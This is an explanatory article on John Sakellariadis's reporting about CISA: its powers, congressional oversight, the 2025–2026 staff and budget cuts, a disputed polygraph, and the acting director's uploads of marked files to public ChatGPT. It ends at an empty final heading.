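# John Sakellariadis's reporting on Congress, AI and cybersecurity

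## The reporter, the agency and the committees

John Sakellariadis is a journalist who has covered cybersecurity since August 2022 for Politico, a news organisation focused on government and politics. Much of his reporting covers the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that defends civilian federal networks and helps protect critical infrastructure, meaning the power, water, hospital, banking and telecommunications systems a society depends on. Congress created CISA in 2018, funds it every year and has argued over it for much of its existence. Since 2025 the arguments have included staff cuts, an acting director's use of ChatGPT and the arrival of AI models that can hack.

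### Career and beat

Sakellariadis joined Politico after a year in Athens, where he studied European Union cybersecurity on a Fulbright grant, according to Roush (2022), in *Politico hires Sakellariadis to cover cybersecurity*. He had degrees from Harvard and Columbia, and had written for the online magazine Slate and for The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Earlier that August, a Washington think tank had published his long study of ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays.

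That study, the Atlantic Council's *Behind the rise of ransomware* (2022), sets out what he thought Congress should do, something news reporters seldom do in print. His explanation for the wave of attacks in 2021 was mostly economic. Early ransomware gangs demanded small sums from as many people as they could. One strain, CryptoLocker, took in about $27 million over two months in 2013 with ransoms of $300 to $750, although only 30 percent of its victims paid. Between 2016 and 2019 criminals switched to breaking into a single organisation's network and encrypting thousands of its machines at once. The average payment rose from under $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 to nearly $240,000 two years later, which attracted better-organised gangs.

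He did not expect a quick solution, because Russia sheltered many of the gangs, cryptocurrency exchanges in loosely regulated places cashed out their takings, and the usual victims were small and medium-sized organisations that could not afford decent security. So he asked Congress to give smaller organisations tax relief for adopting good security practices and a tax credit for hiring people with cybersecurity skills. He also wanted a law requiring every organisation in the United States to report ransom payments to DHS, which would publish anonymised totals each quarter.

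The case for compulsory reporting rested on how unreliable the existing figures were. Google researchers estimated that the two most prolific mass-market ransomware strains of their day had earned $7.8 million and $6.9 million, but the FBI put ransom payments at $209 million for the first three months of 2016 alone. Congress had just passed a reporting law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Sakellariadis welcomed it but thought it too narrow because it covers only organisations in critical infrastructure sectors.

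*Announcement from Managing Editor Mike Zapler and Executive Editor Dafna Linzer*, a Politico staff memo, placed Sakellariadis and his colleagues Maggie Miller and Eric Geller on the national security team. Another memo, which the trade magazine Editor & Publisher ran as *POLITICO announces Transatlantic Security Team*, made the cybersecurity reporters a separate unit with its own editor. In that memo, Politico's managers said cybersecurity touches election tampering, digital warfare, energy security and medical privacy, and they praised the team's work for paying subscribers in particular. Sakellariadis shared a byline with Miller on a February 2025 story about CISA's staff, and wrote the January 2026 story about the agency's acting director and ChatGPT.

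### What CISA can and cannot order

CISA's authority is strongest inside the government. Civilian agencies must follow the binding operational directives that DHS issues. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's own policy research staff, lists these directives in *Federal Cybersecurity* among the rules governing agencies' security, alongside laws such as the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. CISA first used its emergency version of this power in January 2019, when an attacker was tampering with the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. The agency also supplies other departments with monitoring tools and helps them respond to break-ins.

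CISA mostly has to ask for cooperation outside the federal government. Private companies own much of the country's critical infrastructure, and the agency coordinates voluntary partnerships with them across 16 sectors. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains that the success of a federal initiative often depends on whether those companies are willing to take part, spend money on security and report break-ins that may embarrass them. It found that some partnerships drew little interest, while others seem to have helped lively professional communities grow. The statute that sets out the agency's duties, published on govinfo, also requires the director to provide training to bodies outside the federal government and appoint a cybersecurity coordinator in each state, but a water utility, for example, can decline these services.

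There are two partial exceptions. Since 2021 CISA has been able to issue administrative subpoenas to find out who owns an internet-connected infrastructure device with a known weakness. It issued 47 that year. CISA can then warn the owner, but the subpoena gives it no power to make the owner fix anything. The other exception is the 2022 reporting law that Sakellariadis found too narrow. CISA's *Resources for Lawyers* describes these powers as regulatory and notes that companies' duty to report incidents and ransom payments begins only once CISA has finished writing a formal rule.

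### How Congress controls the agency

Congress influences an agency most directly through appropriations, the yearly laws that set what it may spend. Through them, Congress can expand a programme, cut its funding or attach conditions to it. The appropriations subcommittees on homeland security, one in each chamber, write the first drafts. In October 2023, Eric Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, told a House subcommittee that a government shutdown, which can follow if Congress fails to pass funding, would halt the agency's nonessential work, including the design and deployment of new protections.

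Authorising laws define the agency and its powers. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee handle most of these laws, and the House committee has a cybersecurity subcommittee, chaired by Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican. In March 2025 DHS ended coordination arrangements that had supported its partnerships with industry since 2006. It needed no vote because the arrangements rested on an administrative decision rather than a statute. Congress could write a replacement into law, an option the Congressional Research Service presented to members a year later.

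The Senate also confirms CISA's director, which gives individual senators leverage. The homeland security committee approved Jen Easterly's nomination in June 2021, but Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, reportedly held up the floor vote to demand that the president or vice president visit the Mexican border. The Senate confirmed Easterly by voice vote on July 12. Nominees have to answer senators' questions in public, as several did on July 24, 2025 before the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), chaired by Rand Paul of Kentucky. Easterly left office on January 20, 2025, and as of October 2026 CISA had since been led only by acting directors, who don't go through that questioning.

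Committees also use hearings and oversight letters, which are written demands from members for answers or records. *Paul Letter to DHS Secretary on Election Day* (Paul, 2024) is a typical example. Paul objected to DHS and CISA leaders attending a conference in Atlanta on the day of the presidential election. He gave the department two weeks, until October 29, to hand over unredacted records about it, including invitations, confirmations and speaking engagements. Paul was then his committee's ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. Such a letter has no legal force by itself. To compel an answer, a committee needs a subpoena, which the majority normally controls.

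Other committees oversee parts of the subject. Senate Judiciary oversees the Justice Department and the FBI, which investigate the hackers CISA defends against, and its chairman, Chuck Grassley of Iowa, has a long record of pressing agencies for documents. The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies that supply much of what the government knows about foreign hackers. A single story about CISA can therefore bring letters from several committees, whose members may want quite different things from the agency.

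### The quarrel over censorship

Two grievances against CISA have merged since 2020. The older one concerns that year's presidential election. CISA ran a website to rebut election rumours, and on November 12, 2020 it said there was no evidence of any voting system losing or changing votes. Five days later, President Trump dismissed its first director, Chris Krebs, over his comments on the election's security. Trump still thinks of Krebs when he hears the agency's name, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

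The other grievance concerns speech on social media. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee, led by Jim Jordan of Ohio, called CISA the "nerve center" of federal surveillance and censorship in a report. Critics point to the Election Integrity Partnership, a research coalition that flagged posts to Facebook, Twitter and other platforms during the 2020 campaign. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation's *Republicans Cozying Up With Democrats To Save Liberals’ Favorite Censorship Agency* says CISA facilitated the coalition's work, and treats the censorship charge as proven. It also cites documents in which a CISA employee dismissed reporting about Hunter Biden's laptop as falsehoods spread to hurt his father. Several large newspapers later verified that reporting.

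CISA has denied censoring anyone. It could not order a platform to remove a post, just as it cannot order a utility to patch a server, and the companies made their own decisions. The dispute is over whether a company with reason to fear the government can ever treat its requests as voluntary. Republican state attorneys general sued over this and won limits on officials' contact with platforms. The Supreme Court suspended those limits in October 2023 and ruled in June 2024 that the challengers lacked standing to sue, which left the question undecided.

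By then the dispute had reached the budget. In September 2023 more than 100 House Republicans backed an amendment to the homeland security spending bill that would have cut CISA's funding by 25 percent, or roughly $750 million of a $3 billion budget. Jordan was among them, as was Mike Johnson, who became Speaker the following month. The amendment failed. At the October hearing, which the student news service Medill on the Hill covered, Goldstein said such a cut would be "catastrophic" and would end programmes that supply security tools across the government. Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican, replied that he had never heard a bureaucrat say anything else about a budget cut. That was a fair criticism, but Goldstein had also offered evidence that known exploited vulnerabilities on federal networks had fallen 79 percent in a year. The figure is CISA's own measure of its work, and it doesn't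 address the complaint about speech.

Federal Times' *US cybersecurity agency funding is under fire from Sen. Rand Paul* (2023) reports that Paul was making the same attack in the Senate. A year later, when Republicans were about to take the majority and Paul was about to become chairman, he told Politico that he would "like to eliminate" CISA. He added that this was unlikely, but that he wanted at least to end its ability to censor content online.

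That interview almost certainly took place on Thursday, November 14, 2024, after the election, although the Daily Caller News Foundation places it in June 2024. *'Eliminate it': GOP senator reportedly wants to 'kneecap' key cyber agency*, from the left-leaning site Raw Story, reports that Paul spoke on a Thursday. AllSides' *Rand Paul wants to abolish agency established under Trump* (2024) carried the remarks on Friday, November 15, and Route Fifty's *Could states’ cyber get trickier under a Trump admin?* (2024) also puts them in November. These outlets credit the interview to Politico without naming a reporter, so it does not belong on a list of Sakellariadis's own stories. Paul repeated the substance within days, telling Livesay (2024) in *Sen. Paul sees addressing censorship as key component of CISA oversight efforts* that he would do "everything possible" to stop CISA from censoring speech.

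CISA's defenders have mostly answered its critics by talking about hackers. At the 2023 hearing Eric Swalwell, a California Democrat, said he could not understand weakening cyber defences while wars were under way in several parts of the world. Easterly, however, addressed the election complaint directly. In ABC News' *Head of US cybersecurity agency says she hopes it keeps up election work under Trump*, from her last weeks in office, she spoke of the trust CISA had built with state and local election officials of both parties and its part in exposing Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence campaigns before the 2024 vote. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, later said more plainly than most that CISA's leaders were wrong about the laptop story but that cutting the agency was still harmful to the country. The two judgements are compatible. A complaint about what some officials did with social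 media companies is a reason to forbid that conduct, but cutting a quarter of the agency's budget needs a further argument.

### From anonymous officials to a formal inquiry

In the notes to his Atlantic Council study, Sakellariadis named the people he had interviewed and dated each conversation, though he identified one researcher only by an online handle. Reporters with sources inside a federal agency can rarely do this, because employees who talk to the press without permission risk their jobs and sometimes their security clearances. The reporter normally knows who these sources are, even though the reader doesn't, and has to judge how they know what they claim and why they are telling it.

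Readers can make some of that judgement themselves. For example, the Axios article's line about what Trump thinks of when he hears the word CISA comes from one person "familiar with Trump's thinking", and nobody outside that circle can test it. Anyone can, however, compare the article's figures for the president's proposed cuts with the published budget request. For each claim, a careful reader checks how many sources support it, whether they saw the event or heard about it, and whether the reporter has seen documents. The agency's reply also deserves a close reading, because a spokesperson who disputes a story's tone or one of its details often hasn't disputed the central fact.

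Half a dozen outlets reported that Paul wanted to eliminate CISA, but all of them were relaying one Politico interview, and one got the date wrong. This repetition doesn't make the report more reliable, though it is easy to mistake for confirmation. Confirmation requires another newsroom to reach its own sources or obtain the record itself.

A member of Congress can turn a story of this kind into a formal inquiry. Committee staff may have heard the same thing privately, but a published account lets the member cite it without exposing whoever talked. The member writes to the agency, quotes the report, and asks for records by a deadline, much as Paul did over the Atlanta conference. If the answers lack detail, a chairman can call officials to a hearing or move towards a subpoena, and members can ask the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to investigate. Grassley's questions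 about the acting director's use of ChatGPT in 2026 also followed a news story.

A senator's letter that cites a news report usually adds no evidence to it, and later articles that cite the senator still rely on the original anonymous officials. A written reply from the agency is more useful because it commits the agency to an account of events, and misleading Congress can be a crime. If the agency produces emails, logs or memos, readers can check the original story against them.

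## Staff cuts and the fight over CISA's budget, 2025 to 2026

On February 7, 2025, less than three weeks into President Trump's second term, Sakellariadis and Maggie Miller reported in Politico that CISA was removing staff who had worked to counter disinformation. The dispute over the agency's size continued through 2026. By then CISA had lost about a third of its workforce, Congress had accepted roughly half of the budget cut the White House first asked for, and DHS wanted to hire again.

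### The first removals and the letters that followed

CyberScoop's *CISA election, disinformation officials placed on administrative leave, sources say* credits Politico with the first report but draws on its own sources. One of them counted eight people on leave: four on the team that dealt with false information, two who had left it but still worked at DHS, and two others at the department who worked on election falsehoods. A DHS spokesperson soon confirmed that a "handful" of staff were on leave, according to Defense One's *CISA sidelines anti-disinformation staffers* (2025), but the count of eight still comes from an anonymous source.

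Senator Alex Padilla of California and Representative Joseph Morelle of New York, the ranking Democrats on the two committees that oversee federal elections, cited the Politico story in a letter to CISA on February 13. They asked how many employees with election duties the agency had put on leave or fired, and what was happening to its election work.

Padilla and Morelle had no written answer by March 4, when they wrote again. In that second letter, published by Senator Padilla's office (2025), they said their committees had heard that more election staff were on leave than first reported. CISA replied on March 7, confirming that it had paused all election security activities during a review and had ended federal funding for the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), which passes threat warnings to local election offices. In a third letter, dated April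 17 (Senator Padilla's office, 2025), they complained that the reply otherwise "offered little insight" and asked for a copy of the review. They were still asking for it in a July 7 letter (Senator Padilla's office, 2025), in which they also asked how many people still worked at CISA.

Without official figures, the two Democrats' letters were inconsistent about the scale of the cuts. In April they described a reported plan to cut 1,300 people as nearly a third of the workforce, and in July they called it about half. With a staff of about 3,400, it would have been 38 percent. The department ignored at least one Republican too. Andrew Garbarino of New York, who then chaired the House cybersecurity subcommittee, said that spring that he had received no reply to his February letter on the staff cuts.

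### Where would $491 million come from?

For fiscal 2026, the budget year that began in October 2025, the White House proposed cutting CISA by $491 million. Its budget office said CISA should return to defending federal networks and critical infrastructure, and promised to close programmes that it accused of censorship but did not name.

Garbarino questioned that explanation at a hearing that MeriTalk covered. He told Kristi Noem, then the Homeland Security secretary, that he was happy to see disinformation work go, but that CISA had spent only $20 million on election security in fiscal 2023, which left $471 million of cuts unexplained. Noem replied that the cuts were in areas where the agency "got off mission" and that its cybersecurity side was stronger than before.

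The figures support Garbarino's argument. Twenty million dollars is about 4 percent of the proposed cut. Brandon Wales, CISA's former executive director, said disinformation work alone had cost less than $2 million, which is under half of one percent of the cut. Garbarino was slightly off when he called the remaining $471 million a 17 percent cut. It is closer to 16 percent of CISA's 2025 budget of about $2.87 billion, while the full $491 million is about 17 percent.

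Lauren Underwood, an Illinois Democrat on the House appropriations subcommittee for homeland security, called the proposal a "death blow". She argued that CISA could not claim to be concentrating on critical infrastructure while abandoning elections, which the government counts as critical infrastructure. Mark Amodei, the Nevada Republican who chaired the subcommittee, wanted to be able to say, if something went wrong, that members had looked at the data before approving the cut. He told Bridget Bean, then the acting director, that a general answer about reorganising was not enough, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House appropriators question justification for proposed CISA budget cuts*.

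### What Congress enacted

House and Senate negotiators agreed on CISA's budget in January 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement for the bill lists $2,218.6 million for operations and $386.5 million for procurement and construction, a total of $2,605.1 million. That is $268 million below the 2025 level and $227 million above the White House's request, according to *Homeland Security*, a bill summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The two differences add up to $495 million, within $4 million of the announced cut, so Congress accepted about 54 percent of the reduction.

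It also tried to stop the loss of staff. Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) describes $20 million for hiring into "critical" positions, split evenly among five programmes. If each new employee cost $200,000 a year in pay and benefits, that would pay for about 100 people for a year, a tenth of the number who had left. Appropriators also told CISA to keep at least ten regional offices and one cybersecurity adviser for every state, and not to shrink so much that it could not carry out its legal duties.

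These staffing instructions are in the explanatory statement, not in the statute. The Senate's text of the bill, U.S. Congress' *HR 7147*, gives the statement the usual standing of such documents, so agencies are expected to follow it but are not legally bound by it. "Sufficient staff" is also hard to enforce without a number.

The bill became law on April 30. The statement set aside $39.6 million for election security, including regional election advisers and the EI-ISAC, which CISA had stopped funding a year earlier. It did not promise the centre the whole sum, but it plainly directed CISA to keep the centre going. In a letter of September 2 from Senator Padilla's office (2026), Padilla and Morelle wrote that the centre had still received nothing.

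### The acting director before the House

Bean's successor, Madhu Gottumukkala, was already in difficulty when he first testified to Congress in January 2026. On December 21, 2025, Sakellariadis had reported in Politico that Gottumukkala failed a polygraph test and that DHS was investigating the career staff involved. Thompson, Himes and Swalwell (2025), three senior House Democrats, repeated the account in a letter to Noem two days later. Gottumukkala had asked to see closely held intelligence that another agency had shared with CISA. A senior CISA official refused because he had no urgent need for it. His second request was approved on condition that he pass the polygraph. After he failed, the department suspended six employees' access to classified information, accusing them of misleading him about whether he had to take the test.

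Sakellariadis's sources were twelve anonymous current and former officials, several of them Trump appointees, according to Fox News. DHS replied that Gottumukkala "did not fail a sanctioned polygraph", which leaves open whether he failed one the department considered unauthorised. Bennie Thompson, the ranking member of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked him about it on January 21. MeriTalk reported his answer as a denial, but in its account he only said he did not "accept the premise" and would not discuss results.

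Other sources have since supported part of the story. In March James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, and four colleagues asked two inspectors general to investigate. Their letter, published by Representative Walkinshaw's office (2026), relies on Sakellariadis for the polygraph, but it cites information received by congressional staff for the accusations against the employees and their continued suspension. DHS also confirmed that month that its investigation of the employees was over, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS drops investigation into former acting CISA chief’s failed polygraph exam* (2026), which credits Politico with the news. DHS has therefore confirmed the inquiry, but the account of the failed test still depends on Sakellariadis's sources.

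Most of the January hearing was about the workforce. Thompson entered into the record an internal CISA report showing at least 998 departures since Trump took office, including 65 forced transfers to other agencies, as Utility Dive reported. In his written testimony, *Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security*, Gottumukkala (2026) argued for a more skilled workforce, "not a larger one", and he told members that CISA had the staff it needed. When Walkinshaw asked whether anyone had analysed how many people CISA needed, Gottumukkala answered that outcomes mattered, not headcount.

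He said CISA had helped more than 4,000 victims of cyberattacks and triaged more than 30,000 incidents in 2025, and that its attrition rate of about 7.5 percent was below the government average. Without figures from earlier years, we can't tell from the first two numbers whether the agency was doing its work better or worse. The attrition rate is hard to reconcile with Thompson's document. A 7.5 percent loss from a staff of 3,400 is about 255 people, so the rate must leave out most of the 998.

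Andy Ogles, chairman of the cybersecurity subcommittee, nevertheless praised Gottumukkala for "doing more with less". Other Republicans were less sure. Garbarino, now chairman of the full committee, said that effective defence needed continuity in the workforce and clear leadership.

Three weeks later, Gottumukkala went before House appropriators to warn them about a lapse in DHS funding. His statement in *Potential DHS Shutdown Impacts* (Gottumukkala, 2026) finally gave Congress a precise headcount of 2,341 employees, 888 of whom (38 percent) would keep working without pay. They would respond to imminent threats and run the round-the-clock operations centre. Planning, new technical work and work on the unfinished incident-reporting rule would stop. DHS funding did lapse, for more than a month.

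### The department changes course

The two officials who had defended the cuts were soon replaced. Nick Andersen succeeded Gottumukkala as acting director in February, and Markwayne Mullin, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, succeeded Noem in March. On June 3, less than five months after Gottumukkala told the House Homeland Security Committee that CISA had enough staff, Mullin told the same committee that it should have 2,800 people. The agency then had about 2,200, down from 3,400 before Trump returned to office, according to CyberScoop's *DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin pinpoints optimal CISA staffing levels*.

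Later in June, Mullin said hiring the extra 600 would probably take a year and could not begin in earnest until the Senate confirmed a director, The Record reported in *DHS chief says president has met with likely CISA nominee*. He wanted a smaller, better-qualified staff than CISA had before the cuts, and more reliance on the states. But the administration had not proposed a way to move CISA's savings to the states, and state officials said the cuts had made their work harder.

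The White House budget for fiscal 2027 instead proposed a further cut, of $707 million in one document and $361 million in another. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, put the cut at about $700 million and reported that it could require 900 more layoffs. From a staff of 2,200, that would leave around 1,300, less than half of what Mullin said he needed. Amodei asked Russell Vought, the White House budget director, to explain. Vought said that Mullin had not been there when the budget office wrote the proposal and had not formally requested more staff, but that he himself was willing to work on a request. CyberScoop's *Trump budget boss Russell Vought open to re-staffing CISA* (2026) also reports Amodei's view that nobody thought CISA was fully effective at the time.

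Don Bacon, who chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee on cyber, had already gone further, saying at an appearance with Walkinshaw that the cuts had done too much damage. Bacon's main concern was China, whose hackers he said were inside the American energy grid and planned to switch it off on the first day of a war. Walkinshaw, drawing on his experience as a county supervisor, said Fairfax Water had struggled to keep up with attacks even though it was one of the best-funded water authorities in the country. He said smaller authorities had no realistic chance against a foreign state. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers from both parties say CISA cuts have gone too far* has both men's remarks.

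In June, Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Andersen requesting organisation charts for three dates, starting with the day Trump took office, and regional figures for vulnerability scans, requests for help and response times. Gottumukkala's testimony lacked these comparisons, which could settle some of the dispute. CISA would not discuss the letter publicly, according to The Record's *Warner warns of CISA cuts, staffing gaps in letter to acting chief*. When DHS announced the plan to hire 600 people, Warner welcomed it but said the original staff should never have lost their jobs.

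### Why AI raised the stakes

*Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, warns of attackers "armed with artificial intelligence-enabled tools". Walkinshaw explained how AI adds to the threat at his appearance with Bacon. A sophisticated attack used to require skilled people and money, which limited who could attempt one. AI lets smaller and poorer groups try, so a small town's water utility faces more potential attackers while its budget stays the same. The utility therefore depends more on outside help, which CISA provides for free. This threat became harder to dismiss as a distant problem in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

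Defenders can use the same tools, but each flaw they find has to be patched, and patching in a hurry breaks things. In November 2026 a week of outages grounded flights and disrupted banking and email. Walkinshaw told constituents that officials had shared no evidence of an attack, and that many of the failures seemed to come from organisations rushing to fix weaknesses AI had found. According to Newsroom America's *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (2026), transportation officials traced the halt in flights to work on old equipment.

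This makes a good case for a capable CISA, but it doesn't show that the right staff size is 2,800 or 3,400. AI might also let a smaller staff do more. In June, Mullin called AI a "force multiplier", though he was talking about the department's technology purchases. In August, Thompson, Walkinshaw and other Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to examine how the cuts had affected CISA's work. A month later, three senior House Democrats introduced a bill that would require CISA to assess its own workforce, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026). Walkinshaw had asked Gottumukkala about such an analysis in January.

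### Still without a budget or a director

Hiring has been slow. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearance in September. In November Mullin could not tell Walkinshaw how many fully cleared and working employees the agency had. When he insisted that it had "not missed a mission", Walkinshaw asked why it then needed hundreds more people.

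The director on whom Mullin's plan depends was not yet in place either. Michael LoSapio, an executive at the data company Palantir, had a confirmation hearing on November 19 that lasted less than an hour. CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing* (2026) reported that he would not commit to hiring more staff and that, when Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, asked about the effects of the cuts, he said that as an outsider he could not judge them. Geller's *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (2026) noted that Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and that Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who also questioned LoSapio, will chair the Senate committee that handles his nomination.

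Congress has put off its fiscal 2027 budget decision. A stopgap law funds the government only through December 11, 2026, according to *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026). The law that encourages companies to share cyber threat information with the government expires the same day.

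## The acting director's ChatGPT uploads and the Senate's questions, early 2026

On January 27, 2026, Sakellariadis reported in Politico that CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded sensitive government files to the public version of ChatGPT. Six days earlier, Gottumukkala had told a House committee that the agency had the staff it needed. According to four unnamed DHS officials, he uploaded the files the previous summer, after obtaining an exception from a ChatGPT ban that covered most of the department. CISA confirmed that he had permission but gave different dates for his use of the chatbot. Nine days after the story ran, Senator Chuck Grassley asked for copies of the files.

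### An exception to the ban

Gottumukkala arrived at CISA in May 2025 and soon asked for access to ChatGPT. DHS blocked it for most employees at the time, fearing that sensitive information could be stored or reused outside federal systems. Three of the four officials said he made the request personally, according to TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026). Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT* reports that the request went to the office of CISA's chief information officer. It also says the ban covered every DHS employee, but "most" is probably right, since CISA says other people had exceptions too.

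The files were contracting documents. None was classified, but at least some were marked "for official use only", a label the government puts on unclassified material it doesn't want released. Contracting documents with that label could contain little more than delivery dates, or they could reveal which security products an agency relies on, which would help a hacker. Nobody outside the government has been able to check how sensitive these files were.

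CISA's monitoring systems flagged the uploads in August, and one official said there were several alerts in the first week. Senior DHS officials then looked into whether the uploads had done any damage or broken department policy. The department's acting general counsel and chief information officer took part. Gottumukkala went over the uploads with senior DHS officials and met CISA's own chief information officer and chief counsel to discuss how to handle marked files.

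DHS policy requires an investigation whenever someone exposes restricted documents, with possible penalties ranging from retraining to the suspension of a security clearance, according to TRT World's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploads sensitive files to public ChatGPT* (2026). The fact that a review took place therefore doesn't show whether this exposure was trivial or serious. The findings would, but the outlets that covered the story in January could not say what the review had concluded.

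At least one of Sakellariadis's sources was angry. This official told him that Gottumukkala had "forced CISA's hand" to get ChatGPT and then "abused it". There was already plenty of ill feeling at the agency because DHS had suspended six employees the previous summer after Gottumukkala's disputed polygraph test. This is a reason to be careful with the officials' judgement of him, but a weaker reason to doubt that the uploads took place. CISA's reply, as the outlets quote it, did not deny them.

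### Where the text goes

When someone uploads a file to the public version of ChatGPT, a copy goes to servers controlled by OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot. The agency can no longer decide who reads that copy or how long OpenAI keeps it. For this kind of work, DHS had its own chatbot, DHSChat, which can also summarise documents and draft replies. DHS set it up so that whatever employees type stays inside federal networks.

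The most direct danger is that an OpenAI employee or a hacker reads the company's copy of the documents. A stranger could also conceivably get part of a document out of a later model, because OpenAI may use conversations from the public version of ChatGPT to train its models, and language models sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on. SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT* reasonably presents this as a possibility.

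Mediaite goes further and writes that the public version allows all uploaded material to appear in responses to the app's 700 million users. This greatly overstates the risk. Uploading a file doesn't make it searchable by other people. Any training happens later, on an enormous amount of text, and a model is far less likely to repeat a document that appears once in that text than one that appears all over the web. Users can also switch off training on their conversations, though the coverage does not establish whether Gottumukkala had.

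Software that guards against data loss typically checks outgoing traffic against a set of rules and raises an alert when something matches, such as the phrase "for official use only" or a file on its way to an unapproved website. Such an alert is decent evidence that a marked file was leaving the network, but it can't show whether anyone outside read the file or whether the contents mattered. The number of alerts also isn't a count of documents, because one file sent three times could set off three alerts.

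An alert also doesn't show whether the user had permission. If CISA unblocked ChatGPT for Gottumukkala but left its monitoring on, he would have set off alerts even when using it with permission. This makes the officials' account easier to reconcile with CISA's.

### What CISA conceded

Marci McCarthy, CISA's director of public affairs, said that Gottumukkala "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". She said he had last used it in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had, and that CISA still blocked the chatbot by default. Hansen's *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short-Term Exception* reports that CISA also sent a statement to the trade publication MeriTalk, so Politico is no longer the only source for this part of the story.

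Hansen noticed that the dates conflict. If Gottumukkala stopped in mid-July, he could not have been uploading files in the first week of August, when one official said the alerts went off. Both dates could be right if the monitoring system caught the uploads a couple of weeks late, perhaps during a check of stored records. CISA does not seem to have offered that explanation, but the system's logs would show whether it is correct.

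McCarthy's statement also leaves open whether Gottumukkala had permission to upload restricted files or only to use ChatGPT. If the exception covered only harmless material, he broke its terms, but if it extended to contracting documents, whoever approved it shares the blame. The phrase "DHS controls" does little to clarify this, since it could mean limits on what he was allowed to upload or just the monitoring that produced the alerts.

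Representative Bennie Thompson criticized the acting director before these details came out. He had already questioned Gottumukkala's fitness for the job in December, over the polygraph, and now said he was at best "in over his head, if not unfit to lead".

### Grassley's eight questions

Grassley (2026), the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent Gottumukkala the formal inquiry on February 5. He said he had been writing to agencies about cybersecurity for years, including two letters to CISA about a cyberattack that released information on how American infrastructure operates. He argued that because CISA oversees the country's cybersecurity, protecting sensitive information had to start "at the top".

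The first footnote in Grassley's letter names Sakellariadis and gives the headline of the January 27 story. The next two footnotes cite the same story, even for CISA's own statement. Everything in the letter about the uploads comes from that one article, and he first asks whether it is accurate. The letter shows that a senior member of the president's party took the allegations seriously, but it does not confirm any of them.

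| Subject | What Grassley asked for | What was already public |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (question 1) | Whether each allegation in the Politico story is true | CISA had confirmed the permission and disputed the dates |
| Permission (question 2) | Why Gottumukkala wanted the public version of ChatGPT, with the records behind the approval | CISA called the exception authorised and temporary |
| Scope (questions 3 and 4) | What "short-term and limited" meant, what he actually did and what guidance he had | CISA said he last used it in mid-July 2025 |
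| Documents (question 5) | A list and a copy of everything he uploaded | Unnamed officials described contracting documents |
| Review (question 6) | The unredacted review and its findings | Unnamed officials said a review took place |
| Removal (question 7) | Whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files and, if not, why not | Nothing |
| Continued use (question 8) | Whether he still used public ChatGPT for government business or planned to | CISA's mid-July date implied that he had stopped |

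Questions 5 and 6 matter most because the committee could use the files to judge how sensitive they were, and the review to see what DHS had concluded before any reporter was asking. Question 3 is shrewd because it quotes CISA's phrase "short-term and limited" and asks separately for the "actual scope". The question about OpenAI came about six months after the uploads. Deleting the files even then would have removed a copy that someone might steal, but it would not have undone any training that had already happened.

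Grassley asked for the answers by February 19, two weeks after he wrote. He defined records broadly, to include emails, calendar entries, voicemail and drafts. As a chairman, he was better placed than Thompson to pursue a subpoena, although the letter doesn't mention one.

In *CISA Leadership’s ChatGPT Security Lapse Demands Public Hearing*, a press release from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, its technology advocate J.B. Branch called the uploads "a fireable offense" and urged senators to hold a public hearing immediately. Branch also blamed failures of procurement and governance, "not just individual judgment", which is slightly at odds with the demand that one man lose his job. The release describes Gottumukkala as authorised to upload the marked files, but that was the main unsettled question, since CISA had said only that he had permission to use ChatGPT.

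Members of Congress had a chance to question Gottumukkala in public before the deadline. On February 11 he appeared at the House appropriations subcommittee's hearing on the coming funding lapse. CQ's transcript, *House Appropriations Subcommittee on Homeland Security Holds Hearing on Potential DHS Shutdown* (2026), shows that nobody brought up ChatGPT. Much of the hearing turned into an argument over immigration enforcement. The sharpest criticism of CISA concerned a reorganisation plan that the subcommittee had requested some time before. Mark Amodei, the chairman, gave Gottumukkala until six o'clock that Friday to produce the plan or explain why there wasn't one. John Rutherford, a Florida Republican, told him that CISA had to get its act together. Gottumukkala replied that the agency had not begun any structural reorganisation that would affect its core legal duties.

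### A new acting director

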